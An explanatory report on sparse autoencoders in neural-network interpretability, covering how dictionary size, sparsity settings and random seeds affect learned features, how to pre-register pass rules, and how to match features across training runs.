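# Testing and reporting whether interpretability findings hold across dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and random seeds

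## What a sparse autoencoder learns and which choices shape it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. When the larger network processes a word or an image, it produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The SAE rewrites each list as a short sum of recurring parts, called features. Many of these match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or neuroscience. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, make claims about these features, such as that a model has one for deception or that eight of them account for some behaviour.

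Those features come from a training run for which a researcher chose how many features the SAE would have, how few could be active at once, and, often without much thought, the random seed that set the starting point. Another researcher could have made different, equally defensible choices. Working out whether the claim would still hold under those choices requires some understanding of how SAEs work.

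In late 2026, SAEs are one of several interpretability tools. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Dictionary methods are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June presented a new SAE variant. A month before that, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rival method that turns activations directly into text.

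### From neurons to a dictionary

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes at one internal point for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, and researchers often read a transformer's activations from its residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that takes little compute to experiment on, the residual stream vector has 768 entries.

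The obvious way to interpret a network, one neuron at a time, is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number, and its meaning would be plain if it were active only on the word "blue". But one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Each neuron then responds a little to many concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and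 colleagues (2026) stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

Some researchers now think this explanation was wrong. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its classic examples, including the cat-and-car neuron's family. The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are polysemantic. If this holds widely, researchers will need SAEs less often, but that would not settle whether any particular claim made with an SAE is sound.

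An SAE rests on a simpler assumption, that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , with most of the weights z equal to zero.

The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Barez and colleagues recount that neuroscientists in the 1990s were already breaking natural images into sparse sums of this sort, and found that the parts resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. Older methods searched for the best weights separately for each signal, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model produces. An SAE instead uses a small trained network to estimate the weights in one step.

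### The equations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes z, which holds one number per feature, the feature's own activation. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, and training adjusts all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the decoder vector of one feature, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the classic version, training minimises this loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

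loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm), and λ sets its weight relative to the first term.

Here is a toy case. Suppose activations have three dimensions, the dictionary has six features, c is zero, and the activation to rebuild is x = (3.1, 2.9, 4.0). The encoder gives one feature an activation of 3 and another an activation of 5, and leaves the other four at zero. The two active features have the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is then

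3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 3, 4).

The reconstruction differs from x by 0.1 in two entries, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The feature activations add up to 8. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.08 and the loss is 0.10.

Researchers want to keep the number of active features low (here it is two). They penalise the sum of the activations instead because changing an activation from 5 to 4.9 leaves the count unchanged, so the count gives training no useful gradient. However, halving both activations in the example and doubling the length of both decoder vectors cuts the penalty from 0.08 to 0.04 without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Most SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its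 decoder vector.

Three measurements describe a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Dead features are those that never become active over a long stretch of text, commonly 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. All three had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%, so their reconstructions may have missed up to 35% of the variance.

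### Dictionary size, sparsity setting and random seed

**Dictionary size** is the number of features. Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which about 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The largest SAE therefore had around 12 million live features, about eleven times as many as the smallest, although its dictionary was 32 times as large. Comparisons of dictionary size should therefore also count live features. The share of dead features depends heavily on training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found up to 90% dead features when they took no precautions, but only 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 after they changed the starting weights and added a loss term that revives dead features. A larger dictionary can add features to those in a smaller one, and it may also split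 a broad feature into narrower ones.

**The sparsity setting** limits how many features are active. One form is an L1 penalty used with ReLU, where the researcher chooses the penalty weight λ and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. The penalty also pulls the activation of every active feature towards zero. For a single feature with a unit-length decoder vector and ideal activation a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE understates the activation by λ/2 even when the feature's direction is exactly right.

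Gao and colleagues avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k fixes L0 directly. Two later variants loosen the limit:

- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
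- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero.

BatchTopK replaces its batch rule with a fixed threshold after training, so L0 in use may not equal k exactly. With JumpReLU, researchers cannot set L0 in advance, and reaching a target takes repeated tuning, which uses a lot of compute. According to the appendix of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), one earlier study compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity for this reason. A difference between two such SAEs could come from the architecture or simply from L0.

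Reconstruction error can't determine the right dictionary size or sparsity, because it generally falls as either the dictionary or the number of active features per token (k) grows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that gives an error of about 0.42 of the variance for 131,072 features with k = 32. Raising k to 128 lowers the error to 0.34, while keeping k at 32 and enlarging the dictionary 128-fold lowers it to 0.30. The extremes are useless. For example, an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each, but it would explain nothing. A wide range of settings between the extremes is defensible.

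**The random seed** determines the random parts of a training run, usually the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. Papers differ on which of these they vary, so "we used three seeds" is ambiguous on its own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the starting weights and fed every SAE the same data in the same order. They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect that other researchers' success in matching features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope depended on this shared seed.

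### Why one dictionary is one draw from many

Minimizing the loss does not guarantee the same dictionary from every seed, so the choice of seed may matter even though nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Training runs can differ trivially in the order of their features. Shuffling the rows of the encoder (with their biases) and the columns of the decoder in the same way does not change what the SAE computes. Feature 12 in one run therefore has no special connection to feature 12 in another, and researchers must match features across runs before comparing them.

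Shuffling the features also shows that the loss is not convex. If it were, averaging two equally good solutions could never give a worse one. Swapping the toy SAE's two active features produces a copy with the same loss. Averaging the original and the copy turns both decoder vectors into (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), so the pair can no longer rebuild an activation of (3, 0, 0), which the original rebuilt with one feature. The loss has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on where it started.

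Some valleys hold truly different features. The same x = (3.1, 2.9, 4.0) could come from another dictionary, with decoder vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8):

3 × (0, 1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 3, 4).

The error, the penalty and the number of active features are identical, yet neither direction appears in the first pair. A real SAE has to fit a huge number of activations at once, which breaks most ties of this kind, but some may survive. For instance, if a group of activations is spread evenly around a circle, rotating the features that describe the circle by any angle doesn't change the loss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for part of the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose observed: different runs cover the same region of activation space with different sets of directions.

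A single trained dictionary is best treated as one draw from the many that the same training setup could have produced, and one draw can't show how much the draws vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that interpretability findings should be treated as statistical estimates, each with a stated uncertainty. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the day.

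### Reproducible, replicable, robust

The terms "reproducible," "replicable" and "robust" are easy to mix up. A result is reproducible if the same data and code produce it again, replicable if a new run or new data produces it, and robust if other defensible choices produce it.

Suppose a team reports that GPT-2 small has a feature for legal citations. Another team checks reproducibility by running the published code with the published seed. It checks replicability by training the autoencoder again with a new seed or on fresh text. It might check robustness by doubling the dictionary size, switching from an L1 penalty to TopK, or having a different language model write the feature labels. A finding can pass the first check and fail the other two, because running the same code with the same seed repeats the original training run and doesn't test whether the finding holds with a new seed, different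 text or other methods.

Published papers vary in how they use these terms. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, call features that recur across seeds "reproducible", while this report calls them "replicable".

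## Stating the claim and the pass rule before running the test

The sentence "this model has a feature for refusal" may only mean that some unit in the dictionary is active when the model refuses a request. It may also mean that changing that unit would change how often the model refuses. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, so a researcher has to decide which one they are making before choosing a test.

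Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need. If activations at some layer predict refusals, refusal is readable from that layer. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. Méloux and colleagues treat mismatches between claims and evidence as a separate problem from variation between seeds, and training more seeds won't fix them.

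### Five claims and their tests

The table gives a test for each of five common claims. AUROC is the probability that a feature is more active on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Control features are other features that are active about as often as the one being tested.

| Claim | Quantity to measure | What must recur | Sample pass rule |
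|---|---|---|---|
| A feature for concept X exists | AUROC of the best candidate on new inputs | Some feature with this role, at any index | AUROC of at least 0.75, also among otherwise similar inputs, in 4 of 5 seeds |
| This particular feature is a stable unit | Similarity to its best match in each new dictionary | The same feature, with nearly the same direction | Cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors in 9 of 10 new seeds |
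| The dictionary holds n features of a kind | Number of features that meet a fixed membership rule | The count, at a stated dictionary size | Every seed's count within 20% of n |
| A few features account for a behaviour (a sparsity result) | Share of the full dictionary's effect that the top few features reproduce | The small number, though not necessarily the same features | 10 features reproduce 90% of the effect in every seed, and 10 control features do not |
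| Changing the feature changes the output | Shift in a named output after removing or overwriting the feature | The direction of the shift, and a minimum size | A shift above a preset minimum and 2 standard deviations beyond the average for control features, in every seed |

The seed counts and percentages are examples, and a team can justify different ones. The cosine rule in the second row follows *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). The paper also requires that matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same pair of features.

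A claim that a unit is stable also has to name the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none were with k = 256. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different seeds can cover the same subspace with different features. In that case, a researcher who cares about the subspace should make the claim about the subspace and measure it directly.

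### Naming a role instead of an index

A second run can test whether the dictionary has a feature that is active on bright events, but not whether "feature 640 is active on bright events", because feature numbers are arbitrary.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) tested roles in PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates where neutrinos came from using simulated light signals from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained four SAEs with different seeds, each with 1,024 features and an average of 16 active.

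The main role was to pick out bright, clean events. Another was to pick out events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector does not fully digitise and which are more prone to noise. A candidate feature needed an AUROC of at least 0.75, and had to pass again when the team compared only events that were similar in other ways, such as total charge and number of pulses. Without this control, a feature that only tracked the number of pulses could be mistaken for one that picks out clean events.

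| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bright, clean events:** feature index | 640 | 754 | 617 | 947 |
| AUROC on new events | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Lowest AUROC among similar events | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Passed every control | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Auxiliary events:** feature index | 195 | 539 | none | 706 |
| AUROC on new events | 0.840 | 0.748 | – | 0.753 |
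| Lowest AUROC among similar events | 0.854 | 0.715 | – | 0.731 |
| Passed every control | yes | no | – | no |

The main role appeared in all four seeds, under a different index in each, and passed every control in three of them. The auxiliary role passed only in seed 1, and seed 3 had no candidate for it.

These scores also show why the threshold should be set before the test is run. The main feature in seed 2 missed it by 0.01. Judging only from the table, a threshold of 0.70 would have given the main role four passes instead of three, and the auxiliary role three instead of one. Someone who had already seen the scores could easily have found a reason to prefer 0.70.

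Among 1,024 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, which can produce a false role claim. The team therefore chose candidates on one set of events, scored them on a second and kept a third for interventions. All three sets were separate from the events used to train the SAEs.

Every seed had more than 100 features whose average activation fell steadily as the auxiliary share of an event rose, and more than 100 whose activation rose with it. This result was much more consistent across seeds than the one for the single auxiliary feature. A linear model needed 32 features to predict an event's duration 90% as well as it could with the whole dictionary, and 256 to do the same for its vertical spread. These numbers measure only what the features can predict, so a claim that a few features account for the network's behaviour would also need interventions.

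The interventions showed that a causal claim has to specify which output the feature affects. Removing the main feature barely changed PolarBERT's estimate of direction in any seed. But the team had also trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of PolarBERT's error. Removing the feature raised that prediction in all four seeds, by between 0.19 and 0.61 on a log scale, where the preset minimum was 0.02. Removing the auxiliary feature lowered the predicted error in all three dictionaries that had one, but only seed 1's shift (0.059) met the minimum, while the other two were 0.011 and 0.015. The verdict on the auxiliary feature therefore depended on the minimum, which the team had fixed beforehand.

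### Fixing the rules in advance

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, methods and thresholds before seeing the data that will test them. Otherwise, as *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out, researchers make many small decisions in response to the data, often without noticing.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, pre-registered a test on physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. They expected a trained network to represent the separate terms of its equation, such as the diffusion term, which smooths out sharp differences. After developing their analysis on other equations, they wrote five predictions, the thresholds and the scoring rules into code. They stored a time-stamped record with a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code. They trained networks on three new equations only after storing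 this record, and the code scored the results.

Each score had to beat a null baseline, the score the same measurement gives when there is nothing real to find. Here the baseline was the 95th percentile of scores from 23 networks that were either untrained or trained on other equations.

| Prediction, relative to the null baseline | Items passed |
|---|---|
| A linear model can read each term from the last hidden layer | 6 of 6 |
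| The terms become easier to read between the third and fifth layers | 5 of 6 |
| For each term, some SAE feature tracks it | 6 of 6 |
| A linear model can read the solution's slope and curvature | 3 of 3 |
| The solution's size, which any network represents, does not stand out | 3 of 3 |

All five predictions held, though one item failed. That item was a term the third layer already represented well, so there was little left to gain. Some margins were large. For one diffusion term, the linear model explained 99% of the variance, against a baseline of 15%.

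The rules were fairly lenient, though. A prediction held if two-thirds of its items passed, and the SAE items had no minimum margin. One SAE item passed with a correlation of 0.692 against a baseline of 0.660. Most of the predictions also concerned the whole layer rather than single SAE features, so the strongest results provide little evidence about the dictionary.

Earlier predictions about two other equations had gone less well:

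- The team expected that removing a feature aligned with a concept would harm the network's fit to its equation more than removing a control feature. This held weakly for the KdV equation and was the wrong way round for Fisher–KPP.
- A linear model's score for the slope of the KdV solution (0.994) should have beaten the baseline but fell just below it (0.997).
- The slope of the Fisher–KPP solution should have been spread over many features, but one feature carried almost all of it.

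Patil and colleagues report these failures alongside the successes. They also note that they wrote the predictions themselves and that an independent replication would be more convincing.

In their results across SAE seeds, decoder vectors from different seeds matched with an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. Yet each feature had a counterpart in every other seed with a similar activation pattern, at correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. A claim that feature directions recur would therefore fail, while a claim about when features are active could pass, so the claim needs to specify what must recur.

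A pass rule should also cover tests that did not work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable one as a pass or a failure. For an SAE, a team might decide beforehand that a run with very poor reconstruction or mostly dead features can't count for or against the claim.

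*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a researcher who sets a numerical threshold in advance and misses it can't quietly retreat to a weaker claim. Three of that project's most useful results came from such failures. A paper can also state which stronger interpretations its results do not support. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task), lists these early on.

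### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A causal claim can pass its test and still depend on an assumption that the test didn't check. For example, steering a feature may change the output even if the SAE's directions are an arbitrary choice among many that would work equally well. The result shows that the direction affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's basic units.

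Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state these assumptions. In the first round, one coder reviewed ten hand-picked papers. None had a section on the assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight wholly or partly substituted a performance measure, such as the effect of removing a component, for a statement of assumptions.

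In the second round, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that made the substitution under a strict rule for resolving their disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. Their agreement on this question was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules and put more weight on the absence of dedicated sections.

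That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would not normally mention a section in the body of a paper. Only the first round searched the main text, so the finding is based on ten papers.

Even so, the disclosure rule that Lin and Liu propose is sensible without a precise estimate of how common the problem is. It asks authors to:

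1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

In an SAE study, the fourth item could be a pass rule from the table above, such as requiring the effect to reappear in every new dictionary. Lin and Liu accept that the section could turn into boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

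### Keeping room for exploration

People value SAEs largely because they turn up things nobody thought to look for, and fixed rules could discourage that kind of exploration. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) raise the concern that pre-registration may push their field towards confirming existing ideas and make researchers less willing to take risks. Few psychologists seem to share this worry. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, about 7% named discouraging exploratory work as a drawback, and 13% saw it as a possible result of making pre-registration compulsory.

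The usual reply is that exploration doesn't need pre-registration. A researcher can browse one dictionary, write down whatever looks interesting, and then test it on a run that played no part in the search. *Preregistration of exploratory research* explains that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it, so the second run is essential. Papers can then mark which stage each result came from. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values inside language models, labels each analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, a pilot, or a later addition for which the team wrote down how to interpret the result before seeing it.

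This reply is particularly strong for SAEs, because a researcher can produce a new run by changing the seed, whereas a psychologist has to recruit new participants. The main obstacle is the compute needed to train very large dictionaries. Testing on fresh text takes less compute, but it shows only whether the finding holds on new inputs, not whether it holds under a new seed.

When runs take little compute, it is also easier to cheat by training the SAE and looking at the results before registering a prediction. A time stamp can't rule this out, because it only shows when the prediction was registered. *Natural Ungrokking* partly deals with this by naming three replication seeds before training on them and leaving the results unopened for a later test. A stricter version would have someone outside the team pick the seeds after registration.

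## Matching features between two dictionaries

A pass rule such as "cosine above 0.7 in 9 of 10 new seeds" requires a way to find a feature's counterpart in a new dictionary. Feature numbers don't match across dictionaries, so researchers compare the features themselves, most often by the directions of their decoder vectors.

### From decoder vectors to matches

The usual procedure has six steps:

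1. Put both dictionaries in the same coordinates. A researcher who rescaled the activations before training has to convert the decoder vectors back, as Gerasimov and colleagues do.
2. Remove dead features, whose decoder vectors describe nothing in the data. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a shortcut that needs no text, and keeps only features whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.1.
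3. Divide every decoder vector by its length, so that only its direction counts.
4. Compute the cosine between every vector in one dictionary and every vector in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
5. Pair up the features.
6. Count a pair as the same feature if its cosine reaches the match threshold, commonly 0.7.

There are two common ways to do the pairing in step 5. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, with these cosines:

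| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the feature in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. For example, A1 and A2 might both match B1, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.90, while A3 matches B3 with a cosine of 0.40. The mean is then 0.75, and two of the three features have a match above a threshold of 0.7.

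One-to-one matching allows each feature in B only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The mean falls to 0.65, and only one pair reaches 0.7. Three features in each dictionary allow six pairings, but 20 allow more than two quintillion, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one without trying them all.

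Which answer is better depends on the claim. Nearest-neighbour matching correctly gives A2 a match if the claim is that B contains something close to it, but counting B1 twice inflates the result if the claim is about how many features the two dictionaries have in common. The result of nearest-neighbour matching also depends on which dictionary one starts from. Starting from B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, which gives a lower mean of 0.65 and one match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* averages the results from both starting points.

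One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine similarity across all pairs, so it can pass over a feature's nearest neighbour. For example, of the two toy dictionaries that rebuilt (3, 3, 4) equally well, one had the decoder vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the other had (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The nearest neighbour of (0, 0.6, 0.8) is (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.64. But pairing them leaves the other two vectors with a cosine of 0, for a total of 0.64. The Hungarian algorithm therefore swaps the partners, which gives both pairs a cosine of 0.60 and a total of 1.20.

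On real dictionaries of the same size, the two methods mostly give the same results. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of matched features that each method produced for GPT-2 and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of method hardly changed the share of features that matched. When the two methods gave a feature different scores, its nearest neighbour was already matched to another feature.

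The two methods therefore differ mainly in running time. Nearest-neighbour matching needs only the table of cosines, whereas the running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a running time of a few hours on a multi-core processor for one pair of dictionaries with 65,536 features. That is fine for a few seeds but slow for the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. The two methods may also stop agreeing when the dictionaries differ in size, because one feature can match several in the larger dictionary.

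### The average and what it hides

Song and colleagues propose a single score for how well two dictionaries agree, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with F features each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/F) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder vectors of a pair. The worked example has a PW-MCC of 0.65. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

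The vertical bars remove the sign of the cosine, so a vector and its exact opposite count as a perfect match. The score comes from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign matters in an SAE. Feature activations can't be negative, so two features with opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions. PW-MCC users should therefore check how many matched pairs have a negative cosine.

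A larger problem is that very different sets of matches can have the same average. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.80, or that three-quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine similarity of 0.20. At a threshold of 0.7, all features match in the first case and only 75% in the second.

Song and colleagues reached a matching score of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The 2025 version of their paper, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), breaks the result down for dictionaries of 16,384 features. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Of the roughly 2,700 pairs below that, 345 were below 0.20. The low scores were concentrated among rare features. Features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones,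 so the overall 0.80 is of little use to a researcher studying one rare feature.

Counting matched features avoids some of this, and reporting a separate result for each feature avoids more. Gerasimov and colleagues take one dictionary as the anchor and count, for each of its features, how many of the other dictionaries contain a match. Dividing that count by the number of other dictionaries gives an estimate of the probability that the feature reappears. This probability is what someone using the feature wants to know, although estimating it precisely takes many seeds.

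PW-MCC is still useful for comparing training methods, where the whole dictionary matters. Song and colleagues recommend it as a standard score for new architectures and for SAEs that other people will reuse. They accept that a one-off study may have better uses for the compute, but want it to list the missing score as a limitation. They warn that consistent features can still lead to plausible but wrong explanations.

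### Four ways to compare two features

Decoder vectors are only one basis for comparison. The main alternatives are:

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | What the feature adds to the reconstruction | Ignores when the feature is active |
| Encoder cosine | Which direction in the input activates the feature | Can shift when neighbouring features change |
| Activation correlation | When, and how strongly, the feature is active on the same inputs | Depends on the inputs, and rare features need a lot of them |
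| Effect on the output | How the network's output changes when a researcher removes the feature | Takes the most compute, and is noisy for weak features |

Many SAEs start training with identical encoder and decoder vectors, which then diverge because they do different jobs. The encoder has to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, so if one dictionary contains an extra feature nearby, the original feature's encoder vector may tilt away from the extra one while its decoder vector stays the same.

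Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm once on each set of vectors, and require the same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. In their main pair of dictionaries, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two runs agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they didn't. Most of the disagreements involved features that would have failed the threshold anyway, so requiring the same partner excludes few additional matches.

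Agreement on the partner is weak evidence on its own, however, because the best available partner can still be a poor match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens from the language model Gemma-2-2B, 67% of features had the same partner in both matchings, but only 2% also had both cosines above 0.7.

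Two features can have different decoder vectors and still be active on the same inputs, as Patil and colleagues found in their physics networks. The high correlations they reported should be read with care, partly because the activations are patterns over the domain of an equation, and smooth patterns can correlate strongly by chance. A high correlation between activations should therefore be compared with the correlation expected by chance for such patterns.

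*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that longer training raised the agreement between decoder vectors while the agreement between activations lagged behind. A researcher who cares about when a feature is active, for example to use it as a detector, should compare activations directly.

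Activation measures also change with the test data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared ten pairs of SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The average decoder cosine, which doesn't depend on the test text, was 0.41 with one-to-one matching and 0.44 with nearest neighbours. The share of features whose activations agreed at 0.7 or more was 29% on stories about one topic and 31% on stories about another. This gap is small but larger than sampling error can explain, and it could well be wider between more different kinds of text, such as fiction and computer code.

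For a causal claim, the most direct test is to remove each of the two features in turn and compare how the output changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared this kind of test with a cosine rule, partly on DINOv2, an image model from Meta. At one layer, the output test produced the same result on both halves of the images for 98.9% of pairs, and it agreed with the cosine rule for 97.7%. The cosine rule therefore predicted the output test's results nearly as well as running the same test on the other half of the images did. The gap between the two rates exceeded the study's preset minimum by the equivalent of one pair in 2,560, and neither resampling nor fresh images confirmed it.

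This is encouraging for anyone who can compute only cosines, but the comparison left out pairs whose removal had too little effect to measure. That omission matters because features that match well can still be inert. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 9% of the features that had passed a test of correlation had no causal effect in an excellent SAE, and up to 77% had none in a degraded one. Some of these inert features had a cosine of almost exactly 1. A high cosine therefore suggests that two features will have similar effects if they have any, but showing that they have any takes a separate intervention.

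### How much similarity chance produces

Two dictionaries may not agree at all even if their matched features have an average cosine of 0.27. Nearest-neighbour matching keeps the highest of thousands of cosines for each feature, and that maximum is above zero even for random vectors.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of F draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. The best of F random cosines is therefore about

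√(2 ln F / d).

For a dictionary of 16,384 features on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the best cosine is about 4.4 times that, or 0.16. (This approximation is slightly high; a more exact calculation gives 0.14.) Enlarging the dictionary to a million features raises the estimate only to 0.19. The number of dimensions matters much more, which is why Patil and colleagues had a null baseline as high as 0.255 for their small networks.

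*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026) derives a more precise version of this baseline. Its predictions came within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries with 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the average best-match cosine similarity between seeds eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline. In Pythia-410M, a larger language model, it was 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline.

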